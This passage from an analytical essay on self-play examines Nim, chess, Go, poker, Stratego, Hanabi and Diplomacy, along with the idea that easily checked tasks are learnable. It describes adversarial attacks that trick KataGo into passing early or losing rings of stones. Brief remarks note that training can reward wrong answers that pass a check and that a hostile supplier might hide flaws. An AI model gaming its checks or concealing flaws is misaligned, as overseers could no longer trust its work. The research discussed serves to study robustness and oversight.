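This weakens the case that Nim is beyond neural networks. AlphaZero's chess network saw the last eight positions, while Zhou and Riis showed theirs only the current one. But the trick works only if the previous nim-sum was zero, so it helps a winning player stay ahead but doesn't evaluate an arbitrary position. Learning it was also slow, even with perfect labels. Accuracy stalled at around 54% for a while, with almost all the mistakes in the last binary digit. The result comes from a single training run, and it is still unknown whether self-play could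 discover the same rule from wins and losses.

Noisy labels also can't be the whole explanation, because the first network failed without them. The same paper proves that one restricted class of shallow networks cannot play perfectly from single positions on boards of every size. Ordinary networks fall outside that class, so the theorem is suggestive but doesn't settle what they can learn.

### A missed mate in five

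Blind spots also occur in games where self-play has been extremely successful. Leela missed a mate in five, even with more than a million nodes, in a position from a game against Stockfish 12. The winning line starts with a quiet rook move to c2. Leela's policy gave that move a probability of 16.5%, compared with 35.9% for a rook check on a5, and its value network rated the two about equally.

Zhou and Riis say that traditional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost at once. A mate in five is nine moves deep, counting both players. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are about 2 × 10^13 possible sequences, but alpha-beta with ideal move ordering needs to examine only about 25 million of them. Stockfish could do that in less than a second at the speed it reached against AlphaZero.

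Leela's policy gave the winning first move the second-highest prior, so the trouble was probably deeper in the line, where one move with a low prior would be enough to keep the search from reaching the checkmate. We can't infer from one position how common such failures are. Leela is still far stronger than any human player, and most of its opponents can't find these positions either.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

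Wang and colleagues looked systematically for blind spots in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used that network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass.

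The first adversary beat KataGo, which was playing without search, in 99.9% of games by tricking it into passing too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer scoring rules gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained a few enemy stones. Human players would normally have agreed that those stones were dead. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could change the result, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

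Repeating the training against the patched program produced the cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a setting at which KataGo is well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

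The adversary otherwise plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would virtually guarantee victory for a professional who received it.

KataGo is not even a champion by Zhou and Riis's definition, because it can lose from the normal starting position to an opponent that a human amateur can beat.

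### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. This nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and also put a copy through nine rounds of training, alternating between a stronger attacker and a better defence. They then looked for new attacks on each version:

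| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a new attacker | 512 | 81% |

The gift attack gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks are all variations on the ring.

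Search helped against some attacks much more than others. The new attacker in the last row trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender. Its win rate fell to 4% when the defender had 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. The attacker from the final round trained with 26% as much computation as the defender, and it remained dangerous at 65,536 visits. So the defences seem to increase the computation needed for an attack, at least when combined with plenty of search. The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, and current versions of KataGo may be harder to beat.

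Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the vulnerability. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs all used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attack still beat this program, although *Adversarial policies in Go* reports their estimate that it was just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

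*When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes attacks that remove some of a self-play program's available actions, mostly in small versions of poker. Carefully chosen removals did much more damage than random ones. This evidence is less directly relevant than KataGo's losses because removing actions changes the game, while KataGo's opponents won under the normal rules.

### Familiar positions and learnable patterns

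KataGo's weakness probably starts with the games it trained on. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an identical opponent discourages exploration. If neither side can attack a ring effectively, rings rarely decide games, so training does little to correct the value network's errors about them. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. KataGo's training evidently fell well short of this, despite using over 15,000 GPU-days.

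The defended versions were trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones, so missing experience isn't the only problem. Human players find all the variants about equally easy to defend against once someone has explained the idea. The network apparently learned to recognise particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers them all, much as the Nim program learned its opening move without learning the nim-sum.

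The evidence from Nim and Go suggests replacing the exhaustive-search hypothesis with two conditions. First, the game needs regularities the network can learn from the positions it sees, so that its estimates carry over to the vast majority it never sees. Chess and Go have plenty of these, while Nim as Zhou and Riis presented it has few. Second, the positions that matter need to resemble those the program reaches in its own play, where its estimates are most accurate. Games against strong human players mostly meet the second condition because both sides try to play good moves, but an opponent can break it by deliberately playing bad moves that lead to unfamiliar positions.

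## Are the tasks mastered those whose solutions are easy to check?

Some of these tasks have been mastered, but the answer depends on what is being checked. No known method can confirm with little computation that a chess move is the best one available. But any program can recognise checkmate, and that was enough for AlphaZero to master the game. The factors of a large number are easy to check, but no published learning method can find them.

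### Verifier's law

Verifier's law, as Wei stated it in 2025, combines a claim about training with a prediction. The claim is that AI gets easier to train on a task in proportion to the task's verifiability. The prediction is that AI will solve every task that is both easy to verify and possible to solve. Wei breaks verifiability down into five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
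2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds at most.
3. Scale: a computer can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Continuous reward: the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

The problem of packing 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties. A program can measure the outer hexagon immediately, and a slightly smaller one is a slightly better solution. Google's AlphaEvolve, which improves candidate solutions by a sophisticated kind of guess-and-check, works on problems like this. Wei expected AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

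Wei reasons that a neural network learns most when it can make many updates and each one carries a lot of information. Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. I think this evidence is weak. As Wei also points out, a benchmark with slow, noisy or disputed scoring would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

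### Short certificates: Sudoku, Hex, chess and Go

Complexity theory has an exact definition of "easy to check". The definition depends on how the work of checking grows with the size of the problem, so we have to imagine Sudoku grids and game boards of any size.

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid can serve as the certificate. An N × N grid has N rows, N columns and N boxes of N cells each, so the program reads 3N² cells (243 for an ordinary puzzle) and compares the grid with the clues. Finding the solution can take far longer. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all large grids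 quickly. This is one form of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer quickly.

*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives other examples of certificates. One kind lets a program quickly confirm that a huge number is prime. Another confirms that a solution to an optimisation problem is the best possible, so a phone can check a solution that only a powerful computer could find. Proving that a problem has no solution is usually harder, although some problems have certificates for that too.

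A forced win in a game is a different kind of claim, because its certificate has to cover every possible reply, as the six prepared answers did in noughts and crosses. Suppose that in chess each side always has 30 legal moves, and White claims a win within five moves by each side. The proof has to answer all 30 of Black's possible replies at each of the five moves, so it has 30^5 lines of play, or about 24 million. For 40 moves by each side, it would have about 10^59. Different lines often reach the same position, which can shorten the proof, but nobody knows how to make such proofs short in general.

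Refuting a bad move can be hard for the same reason. O's reply at cell 8 ended the noughts-and-crosses game at once, but if a chess move loses only after 20 more moves, refuting it requires an answer to every reply the losing player could make.

| Question | Class | Certificate for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Does this Sudoku have a solution? | NP | The completed grid |
| Can the player to move force a win in this Hex position? | PSPACE | No short one known |
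| Can the player to move force a win in this chess or Go position? | EXPTIME | No short one known |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Hex is in PSPACE because a game can't have more moves than the board has cells, and minimax only has to store the sequence of moves it is examining. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a program can solve in exponential time. On large boards, a game of chess without the 50-move rule can last exponentially many moves, and so can a game of Go under the Japanese rules on repetition.

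All these problems are among the hardest in their classes. If every winning Hex position had a short certificate, NP and PSPACE would be the same class, which very few experts expect.

These results describe how difficulty grows with board size, so they don't strictly apply to chess on an 8 × 8 board, which a large enough lookup table would solve. They also concern perfect answers in every position, which AlphaZero doesn't give, so its success doesn't contradict them.

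### Why checking the result was enough

AlphaZero never had a checkable proof that a move was good, but it had the final results of 44 million chess games. Suppose that between equal players one move wins 52% of games and another wins 50%. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 5,000 games with each. Hardly any position comes up that often even in 44 million games, but the network could combine evidence from similar positions. The search also partly checked individual moves, though imperfectly.

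A game result also needs no answer key. *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that a program can check directly, such as a coding task with its own tests, from problems that need privileged information to check, such as an answer key. Checking a competition mathematics answer is trivial with the key but almost as hard as solving the problem without it. AlphaZero could create millions of new games and score them all, whereas a program that trains on competition problems is limited by the supply of answer keys.

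The easy-checking hypothesis therefore fits chess and Go if it refers to final results. But Nim is even easier to check than chess. A program can instantly check who took the last counter, and it can use the nim-sum to check exactly whether each move is correct. Zhou and Riis's program still learned seven-heap Nim very badly. This counts against the idea that ease of training is proportional to verifiability, at least for AlphaZero's way of training. It doesn't count against Wei's prediction, because a language model that can reproduce Bouton's formula can easily write a program that plays Nim perfectly.

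### Factoring and hashing

Some tasks whose solutions are easy to check are much harder than Nim. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product. Checking an answer takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

A wrong answer gives a learner almost no hint of the right one. If a program is trying to factor 8,051, which is 83 × 97, the guess 7 × 1,150 gives 8,050. That is off by only one, but neither number is near a factor. A program rewarded for getting close to 8,051 would learn to find products close to 8,051 without learning to find its factors.

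Cryptographers design hash functions so that a near miss gives no clue to the right input. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits, 256 of them in the widely used SHA-256, and changing one letter of the input flips about half the bits. We can check a proposed input by hashing it and comparing the result with the target, but an input whose hash matches the target in 150 bits is no closer to the answer than one whose hash matches in 120.

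Reinforcement learning researchers say that such tasks have a sparse reward, since almost every attempt scores zero. A typical training method makes a program more likely to repeat attempts that scored above average. If every attempt scores zero, none is above average and the program learns nothing. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

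1 − (1 − p)^n

If the probability p that an attempt succeeds is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63%, so learning can usually begin. If p is one in a billion, that chance is one in a million. For a random guess at a 256-bit hash, p is about 10^−77.

Factoring and hashing have all of Wei's properties except a continuous reward. Wei notes that most benchmarks also lack a continuous reward, and that averaging pass-or-fail scores over many problems can provide one. This only works if the program sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero met that condition from the start of training because two players who move at random still win and lose some games.

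A curriculum can also help. A program could start with small numbers, which it would often factor by luck. It would probably learn something like trial division. That works for 8,051 but is hopeless for a 2,000-digit number, because each extra digit in the smaller factor multiplies the work by about ten. To get further, the program would need a better algorithm. Searching for algorithms is a different task with a much better reward, because we can measure how large a number each candidate can factor in an hour.

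A check's usefulness can also depend on the learner's ability. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 language models released over three years. The earliest models' attempts were so far off that there would have been nothing to grade, and the task would have looked unverifiable. More detailed measurements would have shown steady progress years before the models succeeded.

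### How much depends on "possible to solve"?

Whether factoring refutes Wei's prediction depends on what "possible" means, because the prediction covers only tasks that are possible to solve. If it means that some method exists in principle, factoring is possible, since trial division always works eventually, and the prediction looks wrong for very large numbers. If it means possible with a feasible amount of computation, the prediction is more plausible but harder to use, because we often don't know whether an unsolved task meets this condition. And if our only reason for calling a task impossible is that AI has failed at it, nothing could refute the prediction.

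Decades of human failure are not a reliable sign of impossibility either. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found flaws in cryptography that internet security relies on. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they had been there all along. The statement doesn't name the affected systems, but *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that they include a weaker version of elliptic-curve cryptography. Recovering a secret key in such a system is another task whose solution is easy to check, since anyone can test a proposed key against the public one.

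This somewhat supports Wei, but it doesn't make factoring feasible. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that earlier rumours of a break in RSA, the best-known system that relies on factoring, were false. The two companies also withheld their methods, so outsiders can't tell how much the easy check contributed.

### Is checking easier than solving in general?

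Much of the appeal of verifier's law comes from the intuition that checking is easier than solving. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this intuition rests on a biased sample, because people tend to think of problems in NP, whose solutions can by definition be checked quickly.

In Wentworth's counterexample, the task is to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Generating a solution is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" will do. But verifying solutions is impossible in general, because no program can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

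One reply is that the comparison is unfair, because the writer can pick any convenient program while the checker has to handle all of them. If both face the same question, checking can't be harder than solving, since a checker could ignore the proposed proof and solve the problem from scratch. Similarly, anyone can make a product of two primes by multiplying, but recognising one with 2,000 digits seems to require factoring it. The check is quick if the person who made the number also supplies the two primes.

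Other critics point out that people who delegate work can reject a baffling answer and ask for a program that obviously halts, or for a proof. Wentworth worries that a supplier working against them will look for programs that seem obviously fine but aren't. The critics respond that a hidden flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, which is the idea behind having AI systems debate each other. That helps with the flaws somebody finds, but it doesn't show that none are left.

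Even if Wentworth is right in general, checking a solution could be easier than producing one in the fields people care about. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that this is true of academic research, including AI alignment research. The discussion at that talk included examples on both sides. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, but a digital signature is very hard to produce without the secret key and easy for anyone to verify.

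For training, the check only has to work on the solutions the learner produces, and developers can require certificates, as they do when they train a program on Lean proofs. But training rewards any wrong answer that passes the check, so even a learner without hostile intentions can end up behaving like Wentworth's supplier.

### Different ways of being hard to check

"Hard to verify" is a poor category, because tasks can be hard to verify for unrelated reasons:

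| Difficulty | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Are all the claims in a long essay true? | Money, or cheaper checkers |
| Slow | Is a new diet good for people? | Waiting, or a reliable early indicator |
| Noisy | Which of two similar advertisements sells more? | More trials |
| Contested | Is this a fair tax policy? | Agreement on a specification |
| Prone to hidden flaws | Is this program secure? | A proof, or a thorough search for flaws |

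The essay and the diet are Wei's own examples of tasks where checking can take much longer than proposing an answer.

AI will probably master tasks with expensive checks sooner than tasks with contested checks, since a developer with enough money can pay for the expensive ones. Tasks with slow checks fall somewhere in between. It may be impossible to judge a strategy memo on the day someone writes it, but six months later its predictions have either come true or not. Developers can collect such outcomes and train on them, though each round takes six months, while AlphaZero's entire chess training took nine hours.

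### Persuasion

Persuasion has no formal verifier, but researchers can measure whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which either an AI model or a human tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

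The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

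So AI can outperform experts at a task without an exact verifier. It also didn't need self-play or training on persuasion scores here. The researchers simply prompted general-purpose models to argue with facts, though they chose that prompt because it had worked best in earlier measurements. Much of the advantage seems to come from writing long messages quickly. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

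An earlier set of experiments tested more directly whether measured outcomes can serve as a training signal. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, went from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, possibly because their 12 replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to copy the 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no clear effect.

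This supports a weaker version of verifier's law, in which a noisy measurement is enough for some improvement. But the researchers measured opinion change, not honesty, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The measurement is expensive too. Participants in the 2026 experiments earned about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost about £2.80. At that price, 44 million conversations, the number of games AlphaZero played to train in chess, would cost over £120 million. A program could practise on simulated people instead, but then it would learn what persuades them rather than what persuades real people.

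The choice of measurement also makes a large difference. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A developer who wanted to train AI to change minds permanently would have to wait months for each result and use a very large number of conversations to detect such a small effect.

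## What happens with hidden information, several players or no opponent?

Self-play can succeed without many of the conditions that AlphaZero relied on. Programs have used it to beat top humans at Stratego and poker, where players hide information from each other, including poker with six players. But each missing condition requires its own change to the method, and programs trained by self-play alone do badly when they have to cooperate with people who learned the game separately.

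### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

AlphaZero's search assumes that every position has one value, but this assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. Player 1 writes down a move, then player 2 writes one down without seeing it. The best policy is mixed, meaning it chooses at random, with a probability of one third for each move. If player 1 chose rock half the time and the other moves a quarter each, player 2 could win an average of 0.25 points a game by always choosing paper.

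Suppose player 1 in rock-paper-scissors searches one move ahead and assumes that player 2 will follow the best policy. Rock, paper and scissors all have a value of 0, so always choosing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But an opponent who noticed this would switch to paper, and the position after rock would then be worth −1 to player 1. As Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), the position has no fixed value because it depends on how often player 1 chooses rock.

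Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a variant in which a win counts double if either player chose scissors. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, the three moves earn on average:

- Rock: 2s − p
- Paper: r − 2s
- Scissors: 2p − 2r

All three are zero only if r = p = 2s, so the best policy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. A one-move search gets only three zeros, and it cannot recover those percentages from them.

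Bluffing in poker has the same structure. Gabriele Farina, who worked on the Stratego program described below, says in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026) that each bluff is worth less the more a player bluffs.

Programs for such games therefore aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (one for each player) in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. When there are two players and one wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed not to lose on average against any opponent, as long as neither seat has a built-in advantage.

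### Learning from regret

Poker programs usually approach an equilibrium through regret minimisation. A program's regret for an action is how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual play, added up over all the games so far. If it plays rock in rock-paper-scissors and loses a point to paper, its regret is 1 for paper, which would have tied, and 2 for scissors, which would have won. Under the most common rule, the program then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets, so in the next game it plays paper with probability one third and scissors with probability two thirds.

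Two copies that learn this way keep adjusting to each other's latest policy, but their average policies over all rounds approach the equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimisation applies this method separately at every decision in a longer game. After each simulated hand of poker, the program reviews one player's decisions and calculates what the alternatives would have earned.

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to store a regret for each. Brown and Sandholm (2017) therefore had their program Libratus first solve a simplified game. They merged similar bet sizes and similar hands, which reduced the 2.4 billion card combinations in the last betting round to 1.25 million groups. Solving this game produced a rough policy for the whole game, which they called the blueprint. From the third betting round at the latest, Libratus used search to solve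 a much more detailed version of the rest of the hand.

Searching the rest of a hand in isolation is risky because the program has to guess what cards the opponent might hold, and an opponent who knows how it guesses can exploit this by playing differently earlier on. Libratus guarded against this by letting the opponent in the search, whatever cards they held, skip the rest of the play and collect what the blueprint predicted for those cards. The search then looked for a policy that would leave the opponent no better off for playing on.

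Tests on small versions of poker suggest that this precaution is worthwhile. A policy's exploitability is how much more it loses to a worst-case opponent than an optimal policy would. Safe search cut exploitability by more than a factor of four in every test. Search without the precaution reduced it even more in one game but made it nearly ten times worse in another.

Search also made a large difference in full-scale poker. Without search, Libratus's blueprint strategy roughly tied with the previous champion program, while the complete system clearly beat that program.

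### Searching over beliefs

Pluribus, the program in the 2019 paper, extended this approach to six players. When its search stops partway through a hand, each player can follow the blueprint for the rest of the hand or choose one of three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. Opponents in the search can therefore respond to an unbalanced policy such as "always rock", so it no longer looks safe. Pluribus also works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before it plays its actual hand. Otherwise it might bet only with strong cards, and its opponents would learn to fold when it bet.

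Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues' program ReBeL comes closer to AlphaZero, because it uses search during training as well as in play. It does this by changing what counts as a position. For example, each player might receive one of 52 cards that only a referee can look at. On their turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the real card. Everyone can then update the odds on what both players hold.

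In this version of the game, neither player knows anything that the other doesn't, so a position is a list of 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Every position has a single value. The original card game is strategically the same, provided that both players know each other's policies. ReBeL learns values for these shared beliefs from self-play. A value network trained on randomly generated beliefs instead learned nothing useful, so self-play also had to supply the relevant positions.

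| Program | Opponents | Hands | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus (2017) | Four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 |
| Pluribus (2019) | Five professionals at the table | 10,000 | 48 |
| ReBeL (2020) | One professional, Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 |

The winnings are in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. We can't rank the programs by these figures, because six-player poker is a different game and the estimates are uncertain, with standard errors of 25 for Pluribus and 69 for ReBeL. But all three results are good evidence of superhuman play. Computing Pluribus's blueprint took eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost only about $144 to rent.

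### Stratego

ReBeL has to keep a probability for every hand a player might hold. This is manageable in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. Players reveal a piece's rank only when it fights. There are over 10^33 possible arrangements, which is too many to track this way.

DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the problem by not searching. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues concentrated on stopping self-play from circling around the equilibrium. They changed the rewards to penalize a player for straying from a reference policy. Learning in the changed game settles at a single point, which becomes the next reference policy, and the process repeats.

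Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. At equilibrium, both players choose heads 50% of the time. With a starting reference policy of 99.9% heads, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other, and later rounds move towards 50%. The sequence provably converges to the equilibrium in simple games of this kind, but in Stratego a neural network only approximates it.

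DeepNash won 42 of 50 Stratego games on the website Gravon and ranked third there, but Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give several reasons to doubt that it was one of the best players in the world. Most of the Stratego community had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played against it won.

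Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, which uses search. Its self-play also penalises straying from a reference policy. The penalty and the size of the policy updates both start large and shrink together during training. This damps the cycles without making learning too slow.

The search uses a second network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. This network is easy to train because the program has a record of both sides' pieces in every self-play game. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays the candidate moves forward for up to 40 turns, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. It then shifts its policy slightly towards the moves that did best.

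Search has to stay close to the network's own policy. With a penalty for moving away from that policy, search raised the program's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. Without the penalty, search lowered the rating to 1,733 because it exploited quirks of the network that other opponents don't share.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
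| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses | 38 wins, 2 losses |

Ataraxos also played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program wouldn't adapt. This is a better test than DeepNash's anonymous games, but still much weaker than training an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo.

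### Going round in circles

In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beats paper, but scissors loses to rock. Strategies that form a loop like this are non-transitive. A program that trains only against its latest version can go around the loop forever. If it mostly plays rock, its next version learns paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the next returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, so its results would suggest steady progress even though it is repeating the same three strategies.

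Similar loops occur in the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. An early attack can beat a player who invests in growth, growth can beat heavy defence, and heavy defence can beat the early attack. A common fix is to train the program against its past versions too, so that it can still beat older strategies. Perolat and colleagues note that this had worked for StarCraft and other video games.

DeepMind's AlphaStar took this further with a league of frozen past versions and exploiters, programs trained only to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 it reached Grandmaster, StarCraft's top league for human players, although its training started from human games. That year, Brown and Sandholm pointed out that people had learned to beat the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs of the time after some practice. They suggested that this was because those programs' training methods, unlike those for two-player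 poker, weren't guaranteed to approach an equilibrium.

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that many games have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for overall strength, and the width at each height stands for the number of loops among strategies of about that strength. Loops are most common in the middle, and there are few near the top. A learner therefore needs a population of varied opponents to get past the wide part, and the paper relates the size of that population to the shape of the game.

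*JiangJun* (2023) found the same shape in over 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess). It also found a loop among versions of an AlphaZero-style program saved at different points in training, so perfect information doesn't rule out the problem.

The attacks on KataGo also form a loop. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This loop doesn't fit the spinning top very well, because it joins players of very different strength. A program near the top may be part of few loops among its equals but still lose to a much weaker player that uses the right trick.

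A league isn't always necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information through plain self-play, using only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Nobody seems to have a reliable way to predict which games need a league, so developers have to find out by trying.

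### What changes with a third player

The equilibrium guarantee requires two players with exactly opposite interests. An opponent in such a game does the most damage by playing as well as possible for themselves, and an equilibrium policy already accounts for that. The guarantee holds even if the game has several equilibria and the opponent has picked a different one.

With three players, equilibrium strategies that each player computes separately may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which all players choose a point on a ring at the same time and want to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the three players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria. If each player computes a different one and takes a place in it, two of them could end up side by side even though neither miscalculated.

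Regret minimisation also loses its guarantee of reaching an equilibrium in such games. Pluribus had no such guarantee in six-player poker, so its developers judged it by its winnings. It probably helped that poker gives players little reason to cooperate. The difficulty in the Lemonade Stand Game becomes serious when players need to cooperate.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to build five stacks of cards, one of each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. Self-play does very well at this game. Sokota and colleagues' program, which uses the same methods as for Stratego, averages 24.65 points with two players and gets a perfect score in 78% of games. With three players, it averages 24.86 points and gets a perfect score in 90% of games.

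All the players in those games were copies of one program. In an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), copies can learn that the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". An unfamiliar partner would look for blue cards instead. The final score measures exactly how well the team did, but the team in self-play never includes an outsider, so training can't correct this misunderstanding.

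*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) fixes this by making arbitrary conventions useless during training. In each game, one of the two players sees the colours in a shuffled order. "Blue" for one player may be "green" for the other, so they can't give a particular colour a secret meaning. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), programs trained this way tend to follow a rule that a person could guess: one player hints the number on a playable card, and the partner then plays it.

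Other-play worked with unfamiliar programs and humans, but its developers had to specify which features of the game are interchangeable. That is easy for the colours in Hanabi and much harder for most activities outside games.

### Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory in Europe, and they can rarely get far without allies, whom they often betray later. Researchers have mostly studied the "no-press" version, which has no messages, so players can signal only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an early program on more than 150,000 human games, then improved it with self-play.

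*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested whether a program could learn Diplomacy without human games. Its program, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player version, despite the huge number of possible moves. In the seven-player version, one DORA playing against six programs trained on human games did no better than average. But when one of those programs played against six DORAs, it lost by a wide margin. DORA had learned to play well with other DORAs, but neither way of playing was stronger against all opponents.

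*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) argues that in games that involve cooperation, even unlimited self-play doesn't guarantee good results with humans. For example, if players could send each other messages, a program that learned from scratch would almost certainly not invent English.

Diplodocus, the program in that paper, again penalizes straying from a reference policy, but this one imitates humans. Self-play can still improve on human play, as long as it doesn't drift too far from what people would understand. In a 200-game tournament with human players, including experts, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the Elo ratings.

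Meta's Cicero, which also learned from human games, played the full version of Diplomacy, with written negotiation. In 40 online games in 2022, it scored more than twice the average score of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Human data is useful in Diplomacy because whether an offer of support is a good move depends on how the people playing will interpret it. In Go, a good move is good against anyone, so a program can ignore how humans play. AlphaGo Zero surpassed its predecessor without any human games.

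### A contest with your own past scores

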